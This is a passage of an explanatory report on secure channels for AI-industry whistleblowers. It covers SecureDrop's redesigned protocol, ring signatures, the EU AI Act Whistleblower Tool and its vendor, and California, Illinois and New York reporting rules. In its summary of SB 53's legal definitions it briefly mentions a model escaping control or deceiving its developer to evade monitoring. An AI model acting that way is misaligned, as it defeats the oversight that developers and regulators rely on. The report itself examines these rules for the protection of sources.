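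Analysis with Tamarin helped fix the protocol before the 2026 paper. Luca Maier, then a master's student at ETH Zurich, described an attack on the protocol's first draft in *Missing Message Agreement* (2024), written under the GitHub account lumaier. An attacker who has stolen the signing key of a journalist at newspaper A uses it to sign an encryption key that belongs to a journalist at newspaper B. The researcher's software accepts this key, encrypts the report with it and sends the encrypted report to newspaper A. The attacker redirects it to newspaper B, whose journalist can read it. The attacker never sees the text, but the report reaches a newsroom the researcher did not choose.

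The repaired protocol identifies the intended journalist and newsroom inside the encrypted message and uses the source's long-term key in the encryption. A proof in Tamarin shows that this version provides agreement, meaning that if a newsroom accepts a message from a source, that source sent it to that newsroom.

A proof covers the model, not the software that someone later writes. After the team had revised the specification, the ETH researcher Felix Linker listed errors in the text in *Issues in SecureDrop Protocol Specification*. The specification lacked an instruction to stop if a signature check failed, required checking a signature that journalists never create, and left out any check of the Foundation's signature on the newsroom's key. The prototype now checks the Foundation's signature.

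Berra and colleagues report that the protocol runs at practical speed in a browser. Fetching should require little bandwidth or computation. A clue in the prototype's format takes about 76 bytes (32 for Q and 44 for the encrypted ID), so a list of 500 is about 38 KB. For each clue, the server does two Diffie–Hellman operations and the browser does one. Assuming 0.1 milliseconds per operation, the whole list would take the server 0.1 seconds and the browser 0.05 seconds. Tor's delays would probably be more noticeable.

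### Deniability

If the researcher digitally signed the report, anyone with a copy could prove who had sent it. A journalist who gave in to pressure, or a thief with the journalist's laptop, could show the signature to the AI developer. The protocol avoids this by using Diffie–Hellman for authentication instead.

The journalist knows *b* and the researcher's public key, A, so they can compute Aᵇ, the same secret that the researcher computes as Bᵃ. The journalist could therefore choose a new *e* and write an equally valid message in the researcher's name. The journalist knows they didn't forge the message, but cannot use the ciphertext and keys to prove this to anyone else. Berra and colleagues call this message-level deniability.

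The same property also lets someone who steals the journalist's private keys forge messages to that journalist from any source whose public key they know. HPKE's authenticated modes have the same weakness. Signatures would prevent these forgeries, but they would also leave proof of who wrote each message.

Deniability probably matters less to an AI employee than it may appear. An employer can dismiss someone without mathematical proof of who wrote a message, and a court can accept a journalist's testimony or a file's access log. If only five people received a document, deniable encryption doesn't make the other four more plausible suspects. Deniability also concerns who wrote a message, so it doesn't hide that somebody used Tor. Anyone who finds a passphrase written on paper can compute A and compare it with the key in the journalist's records, and a match would connect the passphrase's owner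 to the conversation.

### From the 2024 proposal to a working system

Freedom of the Press Foundation introduced the protocol in 2024 and said it would encrypt messages end to end, work without accounts, prevent anyone from tracking the flow of messages and limit the metadata the server can collect. *reSecure Drop protocol*, an outside developer's explanation of the early version, already describes a server that handles requests without identifying which journalist made them. The later changes mostly concern message encryption.

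After Maier reported the missing agreement, one of SecureDrop's developers tried adapting the quantum-resistant version of Signal's key agreement. This did not work for first contact, because the full method requires the journalist to know the source's public key before decrypting the first message, and the journalist cannot know it yet. In November 2024, lumaier proposed encrypting the source's public key separately for the recipient. The developers accepted the idea, which became step 4 above. Version 0.3 of the specification, which updated the keys and message encryption, went into the project's main code repository on 22 October 2025 (rocodes, 2025, *Updated 0.3 specification*).

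No newsroom can offer the protocol to sources yet. The prototype's method for creating a source's passphrase is for testing only. Berra and colleagues write that the Foundation planned to begin integrating the protocol in 2026, but SecureDrop 2.16 still encrypts submissions on the server, so sources still have to trust the server.

With the new protocol, an intruder on the server would see only encrypted data, provided the source's browser was running the genuine encryption program, which it would get from the same server.

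### When the server supplies the encryption code

A website sends its code to the browser on each visit, so an intruder who controls a newspaper's server could add a line that copies the researcher's passphrase before the browser encrypts anything. The page would look the same, but the encryption would not protect the researcher. The intruder could also send the altered code to only a few visitors and the genuine code to everyone else, so an expert who inspected the site might find nothing wrong.

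An administrator who installs SecureDrop can download its code and check the developers' signature. The code that a browser receives is much harder to verify, according to Zhu's 2015 slides. HTTPS and onion addresses show which server sent the code, but not whether someone has changed it on that server. Signal largely avoids the problem because users install the app once and get signed updates. An installed whistleblowing app, however, would leave evidence on the source's computer.

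WEBCAT is the Foundation's project for checking web code cryptographically in the browser. Freedom of the Press Foundation wants it to work for any website, and presents it as what will make the SecureDrop Protocol possible. A check of this kind generally works as follows:

1. The developers publish a signed list of hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes at all.
2. A part of the browser that the website cannot alter gets the list and verifies the signature.
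3. It computes the hash of each file the website sends, and refuses to run a file that is not on the list.
4. A public log records every signed list, so that outsiders can notice if the developers sign an unusual version.

The public log matters because a government could order the developers to sign a malicious version for one newspaper. The developers could still comply, but doing so would leave a record that others could find.

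Such a check would not catch a flaw that the developers had signed by mistake, and it would help only sources whose browser included it. An extension would be one more unusual thing on a source's computer, whereas a feature in every copy of Tor Browser would not distinguish the source from other Tor users. Sources would also have to leave on JavaScript, which SecureDrop now asks them to turn off, or use some other way of running code in the browser. The developers would accept some additional risk in the browser to remove a larger one on the server.

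At the end of 2025, the Foundation described WEBCAT as "evolving" and listed it among its longer-term plans. In autumn 2026, SecureDrop still told sources to turn off JavaScript, so it did not yet depend on WEBCAT. GlobaLeaks might benefit sooner from a finished WEBCAT, because its sources already run code from the server.

### Proving a tip comes from inside the company

Better encryption does not make it easier to judge whether an anonymous source is telling the truth. A journalist who receives an anonymous warning about a model may want to know whether the sender works for the model's developer. A scan of a staff badge would answer the question but also identify the source.

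*Crypto-Book* (Maheswaran, Jackowitz and colleagues, 2014) describes Crypto-Drop, an extension of SecureDrop. The source signs a document with a ring signature, which lets the journalist verify that someone in a named group signed it, but not who.

Suppose the group has *n* employees, with public keys Y₁ to Yₙ, and the researcher's private key is *t*. The researcher's software hashes the list of keys to get a number, h, and computes a tag, T = hᵗ. The signature contains T, a starting value c₁, and one number, sᵢ, for each employee. The journalist's software works through the list:

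cᵢ₊₁ = H(document, T, g^(sᵢ) × Yᵢ^(cᵢ), h^(sᵢ) × T^(cᵢ))

H is a hash function. The signature is valid if the calculation for the last employee leads back to c₁, closing the ring. Anyone can choose random numbers for all the employees but one, but closing the ring requires that remaining employee's private key. The finished ring looks the same whichever employee's key was used.

The tag shows whether the same person signed two documents with the same group. A journalist who receives three warnings about an AI developer can therefore tell whether they came from three employees or one.

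The researcher's colleagues do not need to take part, or even know about the signature. Maheswaran and colleagues gave every social network account a key pair, whether or not its owner had asked for one. Several independent servers each hold part of a private key, and the owner logs in through the social network to collect the parts. The full private key is the sum of the parts, so an attacker could get it only if every server were dishonest or hacked. To hide who wants a key, the source anonymously asks the servers to send invitations to a whole list of people. But at an AI developer, the security department might conclude from a wave of strange invitations to one team that somebody was preparing a leak.

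For a group of 100, signing took 0.56 seconds on a laptop, verification took 0.38 seconds, and the signature added 5.6 KB. Both times grew roughly in proportion to the size of the group. For a ring of all 3,000 employees of the invented AI developer, signing would therefore take about 17 seconds and verification about 11.

A signature from a small, relevant group makes a disclosure more credible to the journalist but gives the source less anonymity. A warning about a failed test is far more credible from "one of the 12 people on the safety testing team" than from "one of 3,000 employees", who could work in catering. But if the newspaper's description of the source reaches the company, the company has only 12 suspects, or 5 if only 5 of the 12 could open the leaked file. Enlarging the group with thousands of employees who never had access to the file would not help, because the company can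 rule them out immediately.

Two signatures can narrow the group further. Suppose the researcher signs one message as a member of a 40-person department and a later one as one of 60 people in the London office. If the messages clearly come from the same person and only 6 people belong to both groups, the source is one of those 6.

The tag can also expose the source. Anyone who obtains an employee's private key can compute hᵗ and check whether it matches the signature, even years later. An employer that had seen the signature could also pressure everyone in the group to prove that the tag was not theirs. Everyone except the source could do so, which would reveal who the source was. An older type of ring signature avoids this weakness but cannot show whether two documents came from the same person.

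Even a perfect ring signature shows only that someone with access to an employee's key signed the file. It doesn't show that the file is genuine or that its author understood the test. The company could also have a loyal employee sign a false report to discredit the newspaper. A journalist would therefore still need to check the claims. If the document already contains details that only insiders know, a signature may add too little to justify naming a small group of possible signers.

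## The EU's AI Act Whistleblower Tool

The AI Act Whistleblower Tool is a website where people who work for or with AI developers can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Reports go to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Commission opened the tool on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). At the time, the Office could not yet enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. It gained that power on 2 August 2026 and sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

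AIWI, a group that helps people in the AI industry raise concerns, calls the tool the world's first whistleblowing channel dedicated to AI. One respondent to its 2025 survey of staff at leading AI companies wanted a channel where they could be sure that sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate". AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) includes this response and remains the most detailed outside account of the tool's policies.

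### Who can report, and what

The European Commission accepts reports from people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or of an AI system that the AI Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them. AIWI adds suppliers and says the test is whether someone learned the information in a professional context. On that reading, former employees and outside evaluators who test a model for its developer would probably qualify too, but a customer who noticed a chatbot giving dangerous answers would not.

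Sources can live outside the EU. The Office is responsible for AI products available in the EU, wherever their developers are, so a researcher in San Francisco can use the tool.

According to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a page by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly are mainly those whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT would fall into the first category because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. The AI Office refers reports about systems outside its remit to the appropriate national channel.

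The Commission also invites reports on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as quoted by AIWI. This is broader than what most whistleblower law covers, but the Office may be unable to act on some of these reports, and the law may not protect the people who make them.

Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. A failed safety test does not in itself breach any of these duties, but it could be evidence of a breach if the provider left the result out of its risk assessment or released the model without dealing with the problem. A researcher's report of a failed test would therefore be much more useful if it explained what the provider did afterward. The researcher needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, not proof of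 a breach.

### From the form to the secure inbox

The researcher fills in a web form in any official EU language and can attach documents. The tool provides a secure inbox, where the researcher can follow the report's progress and answer the Office's questions without giving a name. A researcher who never returns to the inbox will miss those questions, and the Office can easily drop an anonymous report that nobody can clarify.

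According to Pingen, the Office has set itself deadlines of seven working days to confirm receipt, fourteen working days to tell the source whether it is competent to handle the case, and three months, or six in exceptional circumstances, to give feedback on any follow-up. AIWI gives the first deadline as seven days, without specifying working days.

Suppose the researcher submits the report on Monday 1 February 2027. The Office would have until 10 February to confirm receipt and until 19 February to decide whether the case is within its remit. Feedback would be due around the start of May, or the start of August in an exceptional case. If the developer planned to release the model on 15 February, the Office could meet every deadline and still not have decided by then whether to take the case. The Office can move faster, so the researcher should put the release date at the top of the report.

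The Office also advises people on whether the channel suits their concern. AIWI considers this advice useful in itself, because it is often hard to know whether a worry about frontier AI is justified, and few AI employees can ask an outside expert without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

### Two complaint channels that require a name

The Commission runs two other channels for complaints under the AI Act, and neither accepts anonymous submissions.

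| | Whistleblower Tool | Complaint Tool | Downstream-provider channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People professionally connected to a provider | Any person or organisation | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model |
| Subject | General-purpose models, and AI systems the AI Office supervises | AI systems the AI Office supervises | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
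| Name required | No | Yes | Yes |
| How to submit | Web form | Web form | Signed form sent by email |
| Follow-up | Secure inbox | Reference number | Reference number |

The European Commission warns on its Complaint Tool page that the tool is "not an anonymous reporting channel" and that people must give identification and contact details. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) states the same rule for the downstream-provider channel. The Commission promises to treat both kinds of complaint confidentially and refers eligible people who want anonymity to the Whistleblower Tool.

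PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* argues that the legal differences between the channels matter more than their shared branding suggests. For an AI employee, the most important difference is that the Complaint Tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, including risk assessment and security. An employee who chose it by mistake could give their name and still have the complaint rejected as out of scope. The mistake would be easy because both web forms have similar addresses on the same vendor's domain.

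Outsiders have no equivalent way to complain that a model provider has breached its safety duties. An NGO cannot use the Whistleblower Tool without a professional connection to the provider, or the downstream-provider channel unless it builds AI systems on the provider's model. This makes reports from insiders more important to the Office.

### The vendor and the web address

The form is on integrityline.app, a domain for Integrity Line, EQS Group's whistleblowing product. EQS is a software company founded in Munich in 2000, with about 600 staff, and its whistleblowing customers are mainly companies that run internal hotlines. The Commission uses EQS's product instead of building its own system or installing an open-source one, so a source has to trust both the Commission and EQS.

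The web address itself identifies the channel. Latvijas Banka links to a site whose name begins with "ai-act-whistleblower", and HTTPS usually leaves that name visible to whoever runs the network, so an employer that logs its office traffic could search for it. If the AI Office asked a developer about a file that 150 employees could open, the company might find in its logs that only one of them had visited the form from work. If it thought the source was equally likely to have reported from work or from home, the same calculation as for the Tor log would give that employee about a 50% chance of being the source, compared with about 10% for each of the five Tor users in the earlier example. A visit to the form is more revealing than Tor use because people use Tor for many reasons, while hardly anyone at an AI developer opens this form by accident.

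The Commission could reduce this risk by moving the form to its main website, so that an observer would see only a visit to that site. For now, a source should avoid opening the form on an employer's network or device.

Whistleblowers can also leave traces on the way to the form. Latvijas Banka's page uses Google's reCAPTCHA, a service that tells people from bots and normally makes the visitor's browser contact Google. A Google employee who found the tool through that page might therefore send evidence of the visit to their employer's servers. Starting from the Commission's own page would be safer.

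### What the Commission states and what only EQS states

The Commission guarantees an anonymous channel, but its page for the tool gives few technical details. EQS's product pages give more, but they describe what the company sells to all its customers and do not show which options the Commission chose.

| Point | Stated by the Commission | Stated only by EQS, about its product |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Anonymous reports and replies | No account needed |
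| Encryption | "Certified encryption mechanisms" | HTTPS, 2,048-bit RSA and separate encryption for each case |
| Who holds the keys | Not on the tool's page | The customer |
| Network addresses | Not on the tool's page | Not stored |
| Logs | Not on the tool's page | Timestamped record of case handlers' actions |
| Hosting | Not on the tool's page | Amazon's cloud by default, or a private cloud |
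| Other companies involved | Not on the tool's page | Mailjet for email, and others depending on the customer's options |
| Tor | Not on the tool's page | Undocumented |
| Metadata inside uploaded files | Not on the tool's page | Undocumented |

The tool also has an FAQ, a confidentiality policy and a privacy statement. A source can check these for points missing from the main page, especially who holds the keys and how long the Office and EQS keep data.

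The phrase "certified encryption mechanisms" comes from the Commission's launch statement, which Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* and Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) both reported. The phrase does not identify the certificate. If it refers to ISO 27001, the standard that EQS mentions most often, the certificate covers how a company manages information security, not a particular method of encryption. The European Commission's *Securing the Digital Space* is slightly more specific about a sister tool for reports on large online platforms. It promises encryption "both in transit and at rest", which falls short of end-to-end encryption.

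### Who could read a report

EQS Group's *IntegrityLine combines powerful security with intuitive case management* describes encrypting reports with PGP, a form of public-key encryption. According to EQS, the customer manages the keys and no third party has access. The page still contains placeholder text and a quotation from a "Paul Mustard" of "AB Company", so it may be an unfinished draft. EQS Group's *The EQS Integrity Line whistleblowing hotline* makes the stronger claim that EQS can "at no time" access customers' or whistleblowers' data.

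If only the Commission holds the private keys, anyone who stole EQS's disks or served it with a court order would get only unreadable data. But this depends on where the encryption happens. EQS never receives readable text if the source's browser encrypts the report, but if EQS's server does it, the text is briefly readable there, as it is with SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks.

EQS calls its encryption "end-to-end", but some of its features are hard to reconcile with the strict meaning of that term. It uses a web application firewall to block attacks hidden in what visitors type, which normally requires reading that text. It also offers machine translation and an AI system that classifies reports, scores their severity and sends them to the right investigator. Both require readable text somewhere. This doesn't prove that EQS could read a report to the AI Office. The Commission may have left those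 two features off, and the firewall could be checking data that the browser has already encrypted. A specialist could partly settle the question by examining the form's code that runs in the browser.

The tool accepts reports in all official EU languages. Agence Europe mentions that it includes translation mechanisms but doesn't say who provides them. EQS Group's *List of Subcontractors* names Microsoft as a provider of machine translation and AI services, and Amazon Web Services as another provider of AI services, each used only if the customer wants it. Both companies also develop AI models. If the Commission used Microsoft's translation, a report about Microsoft could pass through Microsoft's own systems. That wouldn't mean anyone at Microsoft read it, but an employee about to report the company would surely want to know.

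EQS also appears to have customers among the companies that the Office supervises. Its online Trust Center lists OpenAI and Meta, but EQS does not specify there what each of them buys. They may not be buying hotlines, since EQS also sells investor-relations software. One customer should not be able to see another's reports, but an employee whose company runs its internal hotline on Integrity Line could confuse that form with the Office's. Checking the full web address before typing anything would help prevent this.

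### Network addresses, hosting and stored copies

EQS Group promises in *Give your people a safe way to speak up* not to log IP addresses, identify devices or collect metadata that could lead back to a person. As with any web form, its servers and the hosting company still receive the visitor's IP address, and the host may keep network records that EQS's promise about its software does not cover. A source who uses an ordinary browser therefore relies on EQS and the host to keep that address confidential, even though the Commission calls the channel anonymous.

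Tor Browser would hide the address from all of them, but neither the Commission's page nor EQS's product pages mention Tor, and the tool does not appear to have an onion address. The form may still work in Tor Browser, as many ordinary sites do, or the firewall may block the connection. A source can find out by opening the form in Tor Browser, on a personal device and away from work, before preparing the report.

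EQS gives conflicting accounts of where it stores reports. EQS Group's *Features* describes hosting "exclusively in Germany", but the company's list of subcontractors names AWS as the default host, in either the EU or the United States, depending on the customer's choice. Customers can also choose private clouds run by Deutsche Telekom, Swisscom or the French company OVH. The claim about Germany may describe an older version of the product. The Commission would presumably keep the data in Europe, but AWS has an American parent company, and US courts can sometimes order American companies to produce data they control abroad. This would matter most to someone reporting a US developer. It would matter much less if the Commission really holds the only keys.

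Copies of a report may also remain after the case closes. EQS Group says it makes daily backups and stores them for several years in different data centres. If this applies to the Commission's tool, deleting a report from the live system would not remove every copy, and someone who later obtained the keys could still read the backups.

EQS's promise about metadata seems to cover only the connection and the device, since nothing in it refers to the author's name or editing history stored in an uploaded document. The researcher should assume the Office will receive the file unchanged.

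### What outsiders have checked

EQS reports annual penetration tests by outside firms, an ISO 27001 certificate and a data protection audit by the accounting firm PwC under ISAE 3000, a general standard for auditors' reports on matters other than financial accounts. These checks have some value, especially the penetration tests, which EQS says cover encryption, logins and access rights. EQS does not appear to publish the full reports, and it does not publish Integrity Line's source code. Customers can request more documents through the Trust Center, but a source cannot find out what the testers found or whether they examined the configuration that the Commission uses.

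The most recent public assessment is SCOPE Europe's *Verification of Declaration of Adherence* (2026). SCOPE Europe monitors a code of conduct on data protection for cloud companies, and in August 2026 it renewed its approval of the EQS platform that includes Integrity Line. It reviewed EQS's answers to a questionnaire and asked for samples and more detail on selected points, such as how EQS chooses subcontractors and wipes old disks. For IT security, it confirmed that EQS had a valid ISO 27001 certificate covering the services and did no further in-depth checks. The approval is therefore reasonable evidence that EQS has proper contracts and procedures, but almost no evidence about whether an attacker could break into the form.

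The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, keeps a public register in which cloud companies describe their own security. Its *STAR Registry Listing for EQS Integrity Line (legacy)* (2021) contains a self-assessment from May 2021 that has since expired. According to the entry, this version will receive no new security assessments, and EQS maintains it only until existing customers have moved to its newer platform. The newer platform has been in the register since August 2025 with a more recent self-assessment (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Neither entry shows which version the Commission uses. The newer platform is more likely because the tool opened in November 2025, but the Commission could have added the form to an older contract.

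A December 2025 security advisory about Convercent, another EQS product, is disputed and is not evidence about the EU's tool. EQS acquired Convercent from the software company OneTrust in December 2024, and EQS's list of subcontractors shows that Convercent uses different hosting.

EQS Group's *Security Advisory* of October 2026 is more relevant, though it names no individual product. It concerns two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The flaws, each rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, could let someone without an account run their own code on a server. EQS had patched or otherwise protected all its systems by 21 October and found no evidence that anyone had tried to exploit the flaws. However, an intruder who ran code on the form's server could change the page so that it copied each new report before encrypting it, even though the customer controls the keys.

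EQS expects such problems to become more common. Marco Ermini, its chief information security officer, writes in the Trust Center that AI is making it faster and easier to find and exploit flaws, and that no organisation can guarantee to stop every attack that uses an unknown flaw. EQS is also using AI to review its own code. It does not publish its list of unfixed vulnerabilities, which keeps the list from helping attackers but also prevents sources from judging how quickly EQS fixes flaws.

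### Who at the AI Office reads the reports

The Office's internal rules matter more than usual because much of the technology is undocumented. AIWI reports that three designated staff members receive all reports, and that the Office needs the source's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. The Office also voluntarily committed to the confidentiality standards that the EU's whistleblower directive sets for national authorities. According to AIWI, no other EU-level body had done this. The Commission confirms in general terms that the Office has documented procedures for protecting whistleblowers' identities.

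AIWI is well informed but not fully independent, because it contributed expertise while the Commission was drafting the tool's policies and public information. It discloses this and adds that it "cannot verify these protections in practice". Its assessment dates from the day the tool opened, before the Office had handled any cases.

Limiting access to three people lowers the risk of gossip and accidental leaks, but other officials will eventually need to know what the report alleges as an investigation proceeds. Lawyers may have to decide whether it describes a breach, and technical staff may have to assess the safety test. The consent rule covers information that identifies the source, but when only a few people could have made the report, the allegation itself can identify them.

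If only five people received the researcher's report on the failed test and the Office asks the developer for it by title, the company will know that one of the five probably contacted the Office, even though the Office never disclosed a name. Requesting every safety evaluation from the past six months would hide the researcher much better. Sending the same request to several developers would work even better, but it would take longer and produce far more paper. The researcher can use the inbox to tell the Office how many people had the document and to ask it not to quote from it. No software can do this for them, and an official who has never worked at an AI company may not realise how few people see a given test result.

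### Protection against retaliation

When the tool opened, the Commission warned that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the AI Act had no legal protection against retaliation by their employers. According to the statement that Creatives Unite quotes, the whistleblower directive would cover such reports from 2 August 2026. Until then, confidentiality was the main safeguard.

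Pingen notes that existing EU law could already protect reports involving product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. AIWI argues that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so the directive already covered breaches of it. If a court accepted that argument, it would help people who used the tool in its first eight months. Otherwise, it is unclear whether someone who reported in March 2026 and lost their job that September would be protected.

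Mätzler confirms that the Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The protection against retaliation probably began the same day, because the Commission had announced that date as part of the Act's timetable. However, there seems to be no public confirmation of this, and the Commission's page for the tool does not mention retaliation. Anyone who intends to rely on the protection should ask a lawyer in their own country, because the directive works through national laws. The explanatory site artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the directive as requiring each member state to prohibit retaliation. A dismissed employee would therefore normally bring a case under those national rules, and the AI Office could not give them their job back.

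AIWI takes the protection to cover people whose contracts come under EU law, which excludes most employees of American AI developers. In *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, Blueprint for Free Speech likewise expects AI workers in the US to be able to use the channel but not to receive the Office's protection. Some of them may qualify for US Securities and Exchange Commission protection if their information shows that a company misled its shareholders. That requires a separate procedure, so AIWI recommends speaking to a lawyer first and offers to connect people with lawyers who work for free.

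The tool's anonymity is the main protection for the researcher in San Francisco, and much of it depends on how EQS and three officials behave. A colleague in Paris can use the same tool and also has legal protection against retaliation. Under the directive, if someone shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the law presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it had other, justified grounds. To rely on that rule, though, the colleague would have to reveal that they made the report.

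### Use so far

A year after the tool opened, the Commission does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, how many were anonymous or how many the Office acknowledged on time. It is also unknown whether any report contributed to the information requests of August 2026. The Office has good reason to keep individual cases secret, particularly when there are few large developers and a report about one of them could be the only one that month. Yearly totals that did not name companies would carry little risk and would let AI staff see whether the Office meets its own deadlines.

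## Other regulators' channels and a technical comparison

The researcher in San Francisco can report to the EU's AI Office, but American agencies are closer and enforce their own laws. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Each law requires a state agency to set up a way for the public to report serious incidents. California and Illinois also require the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

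### California's hotline and web portal

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its text, California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the state's Attorney General of a danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". This is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers cases where the model does this by helping to make certain weapons, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or escaping control.

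Reporting a breach of the law may be easier. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California protects any employee who reports a legal violation to a government agency, including a violation of SB 53. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer had published a misleading summary of the failed safety test, the researcher could report that without showing that the model might kill 50 people. Contractors generally have no protection under either rule.

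The Attorney General's channel is a telephone hotline. According to a California Department of Industrial Relations workplace notice, which lists the number, the Attorney General refers calls to the appropriate authority. California *Labor Code section 1102.7* requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. A caller can withhold their name, but the phone company still keeps a record of the call. The researcher could not send a document through the hotline, and officials could not ask an anonymous caller further questions unless the caller phoned again.

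The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a web portal for critical safety incidents. On its landing page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES promises developers and members of the public that they can submit reports "confidentially". The page does not mention anonymity, encryption, Tor or a way to receive replies. It also has a QR code, which would open the portal on a phone, and SecureDrop's developers tell sources not to use phones.

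SB 53 requires an incident report to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not require the sender's name. The landing page is on the agency's general website, which Californians also visit for wildfire and earthquake information, so an employer who sees a visit to it learns less than from a visit to the EU form. The portal itself may have a more revealing address.

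The researcher's failed test probably would not count as a critical safety incident. The definition mostly covers harm that has already happened, though it also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Cal OES must review incident reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

California's hotline has a limited duty of confidence, so the Institute for Law & AI slightly overstates the problem when it objects that the state's external channels have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality. But SB 53 adds little to that duty. The law exempts employees' reports from public-records requests, but it lets the Attorney General and Cal OES pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Officials must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public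 safety, cybersecurity and national security. That list does not include the employee's confidentiality, although the Attorney General must protect it when publishing yearly figures on employee reports. Those figures start in 2027. The EU's AI Office does not appear to have published comparable ones.

The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53's main duties. The Institute for Law & AI sees no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene without a violation, and it thinks Cal OES lacks clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The state's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000 per violation. An employee can also sue. Once they show that their report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

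### Anonymous channels inside the developer

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let employees who work on critical safety risks report concerns internally and anonymously. The developer must update the employee monthly and share the reports with its officers and directors quarterly, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it.

A developer cannot send monthly updates to an anonymous person through a suggestion box or a one-way web form. It needs something like a GlobaLeaks receipt, or at least a page where it posts updates under case numbers. The law requires only a "reasonable" process and does not specify a return channel, who should run the process, or what it may log.

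The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to work out who made an internal report, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. Identifying the reporter is easier if a developer opens the channel only to the staff the law requires it to include, because every report must then come from that small group. Employees may use the internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who makes an honest but poorly founded report could therefore lose their anonymity and not be protected by the Act.

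Illinois has passed nearly the same rules as California in SB 315, effective 1 January 2027. California's SB 53 already contains the anonymous process, monthly updates and quarterly summaries that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents as going beyond California. The more important difference is that Illinois will require independent audits of large developers every year from 2028.

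### Other American and European authorities

Covered employees in Illinois can also call the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. The state's emergency management agency will set up a reporting mechanism for developers and the public, according to Illinois Senate Democrats.

New York's RAISE Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the office must let the public report critical safety incidents, with the same four items of information as in California. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Act has no whistleblower provisions. New York's general employment law partly makes up for this because, according to the Institute for Law & AI, it covers contractors as well as employees and protects warnings of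 significant harm to even one person.

Sayidali and colleagues consider the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the strongest federal proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text, with added protection for contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in August 2026.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already takes anonymous tips through an online portal or on paper, using Form TCR. It enforces securities law, so the researcher would need to show, for example, that the developer had misled investors about the test. The SEC pays awards for some successful tips, but anonymous tipsters must act through a lawyer to qualify. The programme is open to people abroad, who received 20% of its awards in 2021, according to AIWI.

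The EU whistleblower directive requires member states to run external reporting channels but lets each decide whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports. Italy's law implementing the directive also lets private-sector employees make external reports to ANAC, the national anti-corruption authority. An employee in Milan might therefore be able to report a breach of the AI Act to ANAC, which already uses GlobaLeaks and Tor.

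### AIWI's contact hub and Hush Line

AIWI runs a contact hub that connects people at AI companies with lawyers who work for free, and says it can do this even for people who stay anonymous. Its network of AI experts supports the lawyers. The hub mainly helps people get advice, but a lawyer can also report on a source's behalf. The regulator then receives the lawyer's name and network address instead of the source's, and legal privilege normally protects what the source told the lawyer. The source still has to contact the lawyer without leaving traces on the employer's devices.

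Hush Line is a hosted tip line from the non-profit Science & Design. A journalist, lawyer or organisation opens an account and publishes a link to a web page where sources can write to them without an account. Hush Line's *Open Source Whistleblower Software Without Self-Hosting* lists recipients at Reuters, Bloomberg and the BBC, as well as The Signals Network. Psst, a whistleblower collective, based its digital "safe" on the software.

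Science & Design's *Hush Line Threat Model*, which borrows from SecureDrop's, assumes that the recipient and the server's operator act in good faith and that the source's computer is free of malware. It also assumes that the source wants to remain anonymous even to the Hush Line server. That anonymity requires Tor Browser, which Science & Design recommends but does not make mandatory. The service removes IP addresses from its access logs and does not store timestamps, but a source who uses an ordinary browser has to trust that this is true.

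If the recipient has added a public PGP key, Hush Line encrypts messages so that only the recipient can read them. Otherwise, an intruder on the server who obtains the database key can read them too. The submission form shows whether the message will be encrypted, and a source should stop if it will not be. Hush Line's homepage now describes the tip lines and chat as "end-to-end encrypted", but the threat model does not specify whether encryption happens in the source's browser or on the server.

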